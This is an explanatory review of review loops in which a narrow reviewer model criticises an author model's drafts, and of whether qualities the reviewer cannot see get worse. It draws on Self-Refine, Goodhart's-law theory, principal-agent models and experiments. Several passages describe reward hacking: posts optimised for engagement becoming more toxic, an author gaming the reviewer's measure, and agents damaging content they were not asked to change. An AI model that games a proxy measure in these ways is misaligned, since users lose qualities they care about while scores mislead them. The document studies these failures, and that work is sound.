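# Whether repeated critique by a narrow reviewer model harms qualities the reviewer cannot see

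## Review loops, narrow reviewers and what counts as a loss

In a review loop, one party writes a draft, another criticises it and the first revises it, for one or more rounds. Language models now fill both roles in many loops, with an author model that writes and normally revises the draft and a reviewer model that criticises or scores it. The reviewer can also be other software, such as a security scanner or a test suite, that takes in a draft and returns complaints. Most reviewers judge some qualities of a draft much better than others, and users often care about the ones a reviewer judges badly. Over several rounds, those qualities could get worse, stay the same or improve along with the rest.

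Suppose a user asks for a short essay on whether cities should ban cars. The author model returns a draft with two comma faults, a sentence fragment and one striking idea, that a parked car is private furniture left in the street. The reviewer model, instructed to list grammar errors in the draft, lists three. The author model then receives the draft and the list and writes a new version. If it rewrites the whole essay instead of fixing only the three errors, any sentence can change, including those the reviewer didn't flag. An acceptance rule determines whether the new version replaces the old one. The simplest rule always accepts the new version, while a stricter one accepts it only if the reviewer scores it higher. This repeats until the reviewer finds no more errors or the loop reaches its round limit.

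At the end, the grammar is clean. The author model may have kept the furniture idea, reduced it to a remark about congestion, or developed it further in a rewritten paragraph. The reviewer's final report is the same in all three cases.

### Self-Refine and current practice

The best-known form of the method comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model M plays both roles, with a different prompt for each, and needs no extra training. Given a request x, it writes a first output y₀. After that it alternates between feedback (fb) and revision:

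```
fb_t    = M(x, y_t)
y_(t+1) = M(x, y_0, fb_0, ..., y_t, fb_t)
```

Madaan and colleagues prompted the model for comments that identify the phrase at fault and propose a change. They included all earlier versions and comments in the revision prompt so that the model could avoid repeating a mistake. They ran at most four rounds on each of seven tasks, using GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Scores were about 20 percentage points higher on average than for a single attempt by the same model.

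The gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to the feedback, because ChatGPT's comment on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded five percentage points when an external source could signal to the model that its answer was wrong.

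The 20-point average mostly concerns qualities that the feedback prompts targeted. The code-optimisation score, for example, counts programs that became more efficient but doesn't measure their readability. An early sign of trouble appeared when the model invented acronyms, as one aspect of the output could improve from round to round while another declined. Madaan and colleagues had the model score several aspects separately so that it could select a balanced version.

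Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) found that models were unreliable at checking their own answers, so in *CRITIC* they added search engines and code interpreters to the reviewing step. On one set of mathematics problems, a GPT-3.5 model scored 70.1% before review, 72.2% after reviewing its answers with the interpreter, and 68.3% after reviewing them unaided.

Software teams now use such loops routinely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look.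 On the same team, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent commonly picks up an issue that a reviewer found and updates the change before its author gets back.

It is less clear how many rounds these loops run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes production systems as using one or two passes of criticism. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one proposed change that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight.

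### Visible qualities, blind qualities and three ways to be narrow

A visible quality is one the reviewer can detect and comment on, while a blind quality matters to the user but the reviewer cannot detect it. Whether a quality is visible or blind depends on the reviewer. For example, originality is a blind quality for the grammar reviewer but a visible one for a good human editor. A narrow reviewer judges some qualities reliably and others poorly or not at all. It can be narrow because it lacks skill, because of its instructions, or because it lacks information.

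The clearest evidence on skill comes from creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared how people and one open-source model rated 200 short stories, half of them machine-written, on eleven aspects of creativity. For the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.31 for elaboration, which is close to length and detail, and 0.01 for surprise. The model also gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, although people rated human-written and machine-written stories about alike. The study tested only one model on one kind of story, and a stronger model might do better. But *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) also found that model judges did not robustly capture the creativity of ideas, even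 when the prompt asked about originality and logic separately.

Instructions can make a reviewer narrow even when it has the skill to review more broadly. In one of the code-review prompts from *Adversarial Review* (2026), the model has to criticise its code "for correctness only". By default, Anthropic's commercial review product looks for bugs that would break production and ignores formatting preferences and missing tests, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. Customers can add guidance to widen what it checks.

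A scoring form can have the same effect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a model judge that monitored a food-ordering agent and could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 125 free-text notes about suspected bugs, and 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms an order. It scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice, the only category broad enough to include them. An author model that received only those scores would try to fix the agent's tone.

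A reviewer's lack of skill can be hard to distinguish from the limits of its instructions. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models both to say whether an answer was flawed and to describe the flaw. Their measurements suggest that even large models have relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques. Such a model looks unskilled, but a better prompt might draw out some of that knowledge.

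A reviewer can also miss errors because it lacks information, however skilled it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which is reasonable, since the answer reads as careful. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

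Designers sometimes withhold information from a reviewer on purpose. In *CoWriter* (2026), a system for writing with a model, the reviewer sees the current document and the writing goal and can look up source material, but it doesn't see the chat in which the user explained what they wanted. This keeps its feedback independent of the writing process. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), the web-page generator's critic sees the requirements and the source code but not what the browser displays.

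The remedy depends on why the reviewer misses a quality. A more capable model may help if the reviewer lacks skill, and a wider prompt may help if its instructions are too narrow. If it lacks access to the material it needs, only providing that material will help. Kumar and colleagues tested the last point with three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. On a benchmark of factual claims where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the source text scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

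Damage to qualities the reviewer cannot see is easier to miss when the reviewer is narrow than when it is weak at everything. When Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine with Vicuna-13B, a small model, it often could not produce feedback in the required form and repeated its first output or made up a conversation. Anyone looking at those results would notice the failure and stop the loop. With a narrow reviewer, the qualities it can see improve and its scores go up, so the user has a fair reason to trust the process and run it for longer.

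### Fall, no change or rise

Over a review loop, qualities the reviewer cannot see can fall, stay the same or rise, and one revision can affect different qualities differently. *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a sample program that Anthropic published for developers, shows this on a small scale. An author model writes a stack (a simple data structure) that can also report its smallest element, and a reviewer model checks the code for correctness, speed, and style and good practice. The loop stops when the reviewer answers "PASS". The first draft was 18 lines long, excluding blanks. The reviewer called its core algorithm correct and efficient but asked for error handling, documentation and input type checks.

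The second draft has 42 lines and accepts only whole numbers. Nothing in the task asked for that restriction, and the first draft would have accepted decimals or words. Satisfying the reviewer therefore made the code less general and more than twice as long. Both drafts also share a weakness. Removing an element from the stack discards it, although Python's built-in lists return it. The reviewer's only remark about the operation's return value was that its type label should read "None or void". The second draft has that label, next to a new comment that wrongly describes the operation as returning the element.

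The lost generality is an example of a trade-off loss, which is a fall in a blind quality caused by improving a visible one at its expense. In the car essay, a trade-off loss would occur if the essay's best joke depended on the sentence fragment and repairing the grammar ruined it. There are theoretical reasons to expect such losses wherever qualities compete for the same words or effort.

Rewriting damage is a loss that rewriting itself causes, whatever the critique said. The author model writes out the essay again, and the furniture idea comes back as a stock phrase although no comment touched it. This loss can occur without a narrow reviewer. It may matter most in late rounds, when the quality the reviewer can see has little room left to improve. Model-written essays can start with no room to improve on some qualities. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026),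 three readers scored 24 such essays, and all 72 spelling ratings were at the maximum. A spelling reviewer could not have raised those scores, but each extra round would have given the author model another chance to change something else.

If the critique causes the harm, the loop needs a broader reviewer. If rewriting itself causes it, a broader reviewer may not help much, and it makes more sense to run fewer rounds, edit only the criticized passages, or make the rule for accepting revisions stricter.

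### What a convincing test needs

To show that a narrow reviewer harms a blind quality, an experiment needs four things:

- an outside measure of the blind quality, meaning a score from people, held-out tests or a separate judge that plays no part in the loop;
- the original draft as the baseline;
- a comparison loop in which the author model revises without any critique;
- a comparison loop with a broader reviewer.

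Write B₀ for the outside measure of the original draft, B_narrow for the result of the narrow loop and B_none for the result of the same number of rounds without critique. The total change then splits in two:

```
B_narrow - B₀  =  (B_none - B₀)  +  (B_narrow - B_none)
```

The first bracket is the effect of rewriting alone, and the second is what the narrow critique added or took away. The comparison includes a broader reviewer because any critic might do harm, for instance by prompting heavier rewriting. If the narrow loop ends with a lower score than the broad one, narrowness is the more likely cause.

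Kumar and colleagues' experiment on instruction following fits this scheme well. A program checked what share of the user's constraints each answer met, so the measure was independent of the judge. The first answers met 84%. Answers revised using feedback from a judge that could not see the constraints met 70%, while those the model was told to revise without feedback met 87%. Rewriting alone therefore raised the share by 3 points, and the critique lowered it by 17. When the model received a true list of the failed constraints instead of the judge's report, its revised answers met 90%. The main weakness is that the blind judge did not see the task at all, which is harsher than most real deployments. However, an exploratory run in which the judge saw the request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage.

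The split is accurate only if the loops are closely matched. An author model with no critique to answer may change far more or far less of the text than one with three commas to fix, in which case B_none doesn't accurately reflect the rewriting in the narrow loop. Good experiments therefore match the number of rounds and, ideally, how much of the text changes.

Many studies include a loop without critique for comparison but don't measure qualities the reviewer cannot see. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a plain request to refine a web page raised its score by 1.5%, compared with 17.8% for the best version from a loop with a critic. This is decent evidence that the critique helped with what the scoring model could judge, but it leaves open what happened to other qualities. The Claude Code team has a measure from outside the loop but no comparison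 loop. Wang reports that the share of merged changes the team later had to undo fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026. This measure also misses faults that nobody notices, since the team doesn't undo those changes.

Outside measures can fail too. A separate model judge doesn't help if it misses the same qualities as the reviewer, and the judge in Tutone and colleagues' study could not have measured surprise. Model graders and human readers can also rate the same essays differently. Human readers disagree with one another most about the qualities that reviewers tend to miss. Park and Han's three readers, for example, agreed only weakly on creativity. With ratings that noisy, a small study can report "no change" despite a real decline.

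The broader reviewer needs checking as well. *LLM Review* (2026) describes a loop for writing stories in which the reviewers comment on originality, imagery and depth of character. Their instructions are broad, but they may lack the skill to tell an original story from a conventional one. An experimenter has to test that skill on stories that people have already rated before using such a loop as the broad comparison.

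## What theory predicts when only some qualities are checked

Much of the theory that applies to review loops comes from the economics of pay. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores faces much the same problem as a user whose reviewer model checks only grammar. Both can reward the part of the work they measure, and both need to know what will happen to the rest.

### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

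Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher. Standardised tests measure basic skills but not creative thinking. Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills, t₂ the effort on higher-order thinking, and C(t₁, t₂) the personal cost of both. The teacher puts effort into each task until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. If the school then raises α, the reward for test scores, Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply the following effect on the unmeasured task:

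```
change in t₂ per unit of α  =  -C₁₂ / (C₁₁·C₂₂ - C₁₂²)
```

C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how much effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The denominator is positive under the model's assumptions, so the sign of C₁₂ determines whether rewarding one task raises or lowers effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. An hour of drills makes an hour of debate harder to fit in, so a reward for test scores draws effort away from debate. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, perhaps because children who read fluently are easier to teach to argue, and the same reward increases effort on both. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens these dependencies to the way different qualities of a model's output constrain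 one another.

When tasks are substitutes, the best reward for the measured task shrinks and can reach zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this with the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality. A fixed wage does better, because the contractor will work some hours willingly and doesn't mind how they are divided between the tasks.

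A language model earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so in a review loop the scarce resource has to be something else. It could be the word limit, the reasoning the author model spends on a revision, or the wording of a single sentence, which can't be both blunt and carefully qualified. Fixing two commas in the car essay takes nothing away from the furniture idea. A reviewer that wanted a caveat after every claim might well squeeze it out. Whether two qualities compete therefore has to be settled pair by pair. (Glenn Ellison's model of journal revision has a similar structure, with authors dividing their time between ideas and polish.)

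Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent spreads a fixed budget of effort over several qualities, each with diminishing returns, and an evaluator checks only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the user's goals, which the agent has partly absorbed:

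```
weight on a checked quality    =  λ·(evaluator's weight) + (1-λ)·(user's weight)
weight on an unchecked quality =  (1-λ)·(user's weight)
```

Wang and Huang prove that unchecked qualities never get more effort than the user would have chosen, and normally get less. For example, suppose the user values two qualities equally, the evaluation gives the checked one that same weight, and each quality grows with the square root of effort. The user would want effort split evenly, but the agent puts 80% into the checked quality when λ is 0.5 and about 61% when λ is 0.2.

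This result is weaker than it looks because it compares the agent's work with an ideal split of effort, not with a first draft. In the 80/20 case, an agent with two and a half times the budget would put as much effort into the unchecked quality as the ideal split of the original budget would. A review loop spends more effort with each round, so the theorem is compatible with the unchecked quality rising every round, though more slowly than it could have.

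A single overall score would steer the author model well if it weighted every quality as the user does. The harm comes from qualities that have no effect on the score, or the wrong effect. Wang and Huang therefore seem to go too far when they also argue that a single score can't solve the problem, since one number carries little information about many qualities.

### When the goal leaves something out

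*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) does compare the outcome with the starting point, and its result is harsher. In its model, the world has L attributes, and the user is better off with more of any of them, but limited resources make it impossible to keep raising them all. The agent receives a proxy goal that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and maximizes it.

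If the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. Under a second theorem, the user's overall utility falls below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the user.

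The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The user's utility is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose those two start at 2 and the others at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources toward the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as the omitted two reach zero. The omitted attributes fall throughout, even while the user's total utility is rising.

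A loop of two or four rounds falls far short of maximizing a proxy, so it might stop while the total is still rising. A first draft also tends to have flaws, such as sentence fragments, that the author model can fix without making anything else worse. Trade-offs become unavoidable only once these easy repairs run out. On this account, the risk grows with the number of rounds, the reviewer's strictness and the tightness of any word limit.

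Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two ways to prevent the loss. The first is to require the agent to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The second is for the user to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, and to stop the agent when that no longer helps. The second works only if the agent never lowers an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. An author model that rewrites the whole essay to fix three errors doesn't meet that condition, since it can lose the furniture idea and gain nothing.

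### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which have different implications for a review loop.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. Any score is partly noise, so a user who picks the highest-scoring revision is selecting partly for luck. The chosen revision is usually better than average, but by less than its score suggests. The reviewer's final report therefore overstates the revision's quality, but this gives no reason to expect harm.

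In the extremal form, the link between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range and fails beyond it. Clean grammar may be a fair sign of care in student essays, but it indicates very little in a set of machine-written essays that are all clean. Further polishing moves the text outside the range where anyone has checked the link.

Causal failures occur when a measure is correlated with a goal, but an intervention that raises the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from code, in which an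 agent that has to reduce measured complexity splits its functions into too many pieces. This improves the metric but makes the program harder to read. Of the four kinds of failure, this one seems mechanically closest to a trade-off loss, because the same step raises the visible quality and lowers the blind one.

Adversarial failures occur only when an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. An author model could do this, for example by writing text to impress the reviewer, but a narrow reviewer can cause losses even without such exploitation.

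### A worked model of the acceptance rule

The following model is an illustration with arbitrary numbers. Each revision changes the visible quality by x and the blind quality by y, where x and y are jointly normal with correlation r. The change y has mean m and standard deviation s, and a is the mean of x divided by its standard deviation. The acceptance rule keeps a revision only if x is above 0.

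The part of y that moves with x is r·s·z, where z is x in standard units. The rest of y is independent of x, so selecting on x doesn't touch it. Accepting only positive x means accepting only z above -a, and what remains is to find the average z among those revisions. Greene, in *Greene Chapter 19*, part of an econometrics textbook, gives the general formula for the mean of a normal variable above a cut-off. Here it comes to φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a and Φ the area to the left of it. The expected change in the blind quality, given that the rule accepts the revision, is therefore

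```
E[y | x > 0]  =  m + r·s·φ(a)/Φ(a)
```

Suppose m = -0.2, s = 1 and a = 0, so half of all revisions pass and φ(a)/Φ(a) is about 0.80. A rejected revision changes nothing, so the average change per round is half the average change per accepted revision.

| Correlation r | Change per accepted revision | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0 | -0.20 | -0.10 |
| -0.5 | -0.60 | -0.30 |

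The break-even correlation is about 0.25. Above it, selecting on the visible quality raises the blind quality enough to offset the average damage from revision. If every revision were accepted, the blind quality would fall by 0.20 per round at any correlation. At r = 0, the rule halves that loss because fewer revisions are accepted. Below about -0.25, the rule does more harm than accepting everything, because the accepted revisions tend to be those that damaged the blind quality.

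The break-even correlation rises with the pass rate, reaching about 0.70 when 84% of revisions pass (a = 1). When nearly 98% pass (a = 2), even a perfect correlation is not enough, because the rule rejects too few revisions. The acceptance rule therefore gives the blind quality almost no protection when the author model is very good at satisfying its reviewer, and the outcome depends on m. The critique can also affect m, because the average revision will be worse if the reviewer asks for changes that work against the blind quality.

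The same calculation applies when animal breeders select for one trait and measure another. In *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, hens from a line selected for egg number laid more but lighter eggs, and hens from a line selected for egg weight laid heavier but fewer eggs, as expected when two traits are negatively correlated. In *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase*, the genetic correlation between prawns' weight and survival was close to zero, and selection for growth left survival roughly unchanged.

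The correlation in the model describes how qualities change together across possible revisions of one draft, not how their levels vary together across many drafts. Grammar and ideas may be positively correlated across essays because able writers are good at both, but that doesn't imply that repairing one essay's grammar improves its ideas.

The correlation r can also change as the loop runs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxies that correlate with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Once a learning algorithm optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under normal driving. The same happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in a language model trained on human feedback.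 The paper's remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states the result with a penalty proportional to √(1-r²), so even a correlation of 0.9 calls for 44% of the penalty required when there is no correlation. The theorem is about training and applies to text only by analogy, but the analogy favours revisions that stay close to the draft.

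The model also makes the optimistic assumption that its distributions are normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the true goal plus an error. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the required score rises, although the score gradually stops distinguishing good from very good. They call this benign. They also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. In that case the expected goal falls to its minimum, because the highest scores are nearly all error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found a similar difference between normal and heavy-tailed errors.

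The tails hardly matter for a rule that accepts about half of all revisions, but they would matter for a loop that generates a hundred revisions and keeps the top scorer. The same narrow reviewer could therefore be harmless in the first loop and do damage in the second. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) distinguishes between how far the evaluator is from true quality and how aggressively the system searches against that evaluator.

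### Drift towards the author model's default

Rewriting may also pull a text towards whatever the author model would have written by itself. Suppose each round closes a fixed share p of the distance between the current blind quality and a default level d. Starting from b₀, the level after t rounds is

```
b_t  =  d + (b₀ - d)·(1 - p)^t
```

If a blind quality starts at 8, the author model's default is 5, and each rewrite closes 20% of the gap, the first rewrite lowers the quality by 0.6 points. It falls to about 6.0 after five rounds and 5.3 after ten. A draft that starts at 3 rises to about 4.3 after five rounds. Drift therefore harms drafts that are better than the author model's usual work and improves those that are worse. This drift doesn't depend on the critique, so it counts as a form of rewriting damage.

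Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived a formula of the same shape for the accuracy of answers. They assumed that each round preserves a fixed share of the right answers and corrects a fixed share of the wrong ones. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones, accuracy moves 20% of the way towards 75% in every round, from above or below. They tested the formula over five rounds with eight models and eight datasets, and the curves fitted well. When they changed the starting accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same value. The model was given the question again each round, with no separate critic. Right and wrong answers are much simpler than originality or voice, so the result supports the shape of the curve but is little evidence of how strong the pull is in prose. Measurements of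 repeated rewriting are a better guide to that.

Drift is one source of m, so it can be combined with the acceptance rule. A pull of 20% towards 5 gives m = -0.2 for a draft at 6, the value in the worked model, and m = -0.6 for a draft at 8. The draft at 8 then needs a correlation of about 0.75 to break even, so better drafts are harder to protect. If the other numbers stay fixed, the acceptance rule also changes the level at which the loop settles, from 5 to about 7 with r = 0.5, or to about 3 with r = -0.5.

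### Why there might be no harm

In theory, a narrow reviewer can be harmless or even useful, because the same work often improves several qualities. Wang and Huang's example is reasoning effort, which improves both accuracy and coherence, so an unchecked quality can "free-ride" on a checked one. An author model rewriting a sentence to fix its grammar may notice that its claim is wrong. Wang and Huang maintain that some shortfall remains unless the checked and unchecked qualities match perfectly, but this shortfall is again measured against the ideal.

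The author model may also preserve qualities the reviewer misses. It has usually seen the user's request, and it can leave the furniture idea unchanged because the user wanted a good essay, not just a correct one. In Wang and Huang's terms this is a low λ, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's it is the contractor's willingness to do careful work without a bonus.

How well this protection works depends on whether the author model can recognise a quality the reviewer cannot see. In Self-Refine, one model is both author and reviewer, so it may well miss the same qualities in both roles. The protection should work better when the reviewer is narrow because of its instructions or missing information, since the author model may then have the skill or information the reviewer lacks.

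### Predictions that experiments can test

An experimenter can test the worked model directly by generating many revisions of the same draft, scoring the visible quality with the reviewer and the blind one with an outside measure, and calculating r from the changes. If r is clearly negative, a loop with a strict acceptance rule should damage the blind quality more than one that accepts everything. If r is near zero or positive, the strict rule should do less damage.

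Drift should produce a different pattern. Drafts above the author model's default should get worse and drafts below it should improve, with the largest change in the first round. A loop without any critique should show much the same pattern. If an experimenter selects the best drafts with a noisy measure, however, their scores will fall at the second reading even if the text hasn't changed. Rescoring the original drafts alongside the revisions separates this effect from drift.

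Trade-off losses should instead depend on what the critique asks for and how scarce the shared resource is. They should be larger under a tighter word limit, and should grow in later rounds, once the author model has made the repairs that don't harm other qualities. Drift gives no reason to expect either effect. Wang and Huang's model also predicts that reminding the author model what the user cares about should help most when the reviewer checks least, because the goals the author model has absorbed are then the only support for the unchecked qualities.

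## Experiments that reward one quality and measure another

Experimenters can test these predictions by choosing which qualities the reviewer judges and scoring the others separately. Some have done this in revision loops, which change the draft but not the author model. Others have used the reviewer's scores to train the author model, which puts far more pressure on the qualities those scores leave out.

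### Critiques that look only for harm

The earliest example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic used written principles instead of human labels to make a model less harmful. The researchers started from a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles about harm, picked at random. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model first recommended an app. Its revised answer called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

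Bai and colleagues scored each version with separate models that they had trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. A score that combined the two also rose. Bai and colleagues show the sizes of these changes only as plotted curves, and they caution that such scores become less reliable at high values. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the improvements from later revisions were less obvious.

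The fall in helpfulness looks like a trade-off loss, but the choice of prompts makes it hard to interpret. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi, the most helpful answer in the narrow sense is also the most harmful, so the designers wanted some of that fall. The curves cover only prompts of this kind, so they don't show whether the same critiques would have made answers to ordinary questions less useful, which would have been a clearer loss.

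Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and telling the model to rewrite its answer without harmful content. For large models, this reduced harm almost as much as revising with a critique, and many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. The narrow instruction to revise therefore produced most of the reduction in harm. This variant can't serve as the comparison loop without critique, because its instruction still targets only harm.

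In a 2024 experiment on two qualities that are easier to separate, Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model rework its own social media posts to attract more engagement, and measured toxicity separately (*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*). Engagement and toxicity both rose as the posts became more controversial. A post can be engaging without being toxic, so the request for engagement didn't require more toxicity.

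### Edits that add evidence

A reviewer can also look only for claims that lack support. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes questions about a passage, searches the web for answers and compares each result with the passage. If the two disagree, an editing model changes the passage. The system handles the search results one at a time, so it may edit a passage several times.

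Gao and colleagues scored attribution and preservation separately. Attribution is the share of sentences that human raters judged fully supported by the evidence. Preservation depends on whether the raters thought the revision kept the original's intent and on how many characters changed. They needed the second score because an editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the whole passage with a document it had found.

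RARR raised attribution from 35% to 43% on factual answers written by a language model and kept the intent of 90% of the passages. An older system called EFEC raised attribution further, to 48%, but kept the intent of only 16%. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission and gave the years of its creation and its report. RARR corrected the year of the report, while EFEC cut the passage to one sentence saying that the commission dated from 2014. That sentence was fully supported but left out most of the information.

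Better attribution didn't require such losses. Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, and the preservation score was still 88%. EFEC was trained on single sentences, which probably explains why it reduced whole passages to one sentence. Its losses are therefore closer to damage from rewriting than to a trade-off for better attribution.

Another test supports this reading. Gao and colleagues removed the step that checks for disagreement, so the editor revised the passage after every search result. On the factual answers, the share of text left unchanged fell from 90% to 83%. Attribution, which they measured automatically here, also fell, from 55% to 51%. In one case the search returned a page about ships' ballast water, and the editor rewrote a correct-looking sentence about starfish to match it, although the page didn't contradict the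 sentence.

Small edits can also weaken a passage's argument while improving its factual support. One passage argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. The comparison with the evidence covered one claim at a time, so it couldn't detect whether the claims still fitted together.

### Feedback on research reports

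These early systems used models that are now several generations old. In a more recent test, *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each agent wrote a report, then revised it in response to a change request from a model playing the user. A judge model scored the revised report on coverage, the weighted share of points on an expert's checklist that the report includes. It also scored citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the sources support.

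Some requests concerned only format, such as adding bullet points or a short summary, and shouldn't have affected the content. Other agents were told only to reflect on their reports and revise them. This is close to a loop without critique, so comparing the two roughly separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of a narrow comment. The table shows changes in percentage points after one revision, averaged over the study's three sets of questions.

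| Agent | Coverage, told to reflect | Coverage, format request | Citation faithfulness, told to reflect | Citation faithfulness, format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | -2.1 | -3.2 | -6.6 | -14.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | -5.9 | -14.5 | -61.3 | -33.8 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | +3.6 | -6.4 | -5.5 | -3.6 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | -0.3 | -7.4 | not scored | not scored |
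| DR Tulu | -0.5 | -2.1 | -4.1 | -2.3 |

Coverage fell by about 1 point on average when agents only reflected and by nearly 7 points when they handled a format request. The format request therefore seems to have done more harm than rewriting alone. The true difference is probably smaller, though, because an agent that reflects on its report may notice and fill gaps, which would offset some of the damage from rewriting.

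Three of the four agents that Chen and colleagues scored lost more citation faithfulness when told to reflect than when given a format request. Perplexity's agent lost 61 points without any specific criticism. Most of the damage to citations therefore seems to come from rewriting itself, although the same revisions also contain losses that depend on the comment.

Agents made between 86% and 99% of the requested format changes, but a general presentation score, which had started near its maximum, mostly stayed flat or fell slightly. If the agents had sacrificed content for a better layout, that score should have risen.

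Even comments about content caused losses. When a comment named one missing item, agents added it more than 90% of the time, but overall coverage fell by 5 to 10 points for four of the five agents and barely changed for DR Tulu. Across agents, the revision damaged 24% to 39% of the items that the previous version had covered. Over up to four rounds, some agents made little progress or got worse, and even the best agents damaged content they hadn't been asked to change and lost earlier edits. The agents ran on models from 2025, so newer models may preserve more.

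### Feedback that covers the whole checklist

Revision can work much better when the comments cover everything on the scorer's list. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten items. After every attempt, they told the model which items it had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from meeting about 19% of items to 98% in five attempts, and most other large models passed 90%. Without feedback, the models barely improved. Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the checklist the feedback covered, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially better when it covered more.

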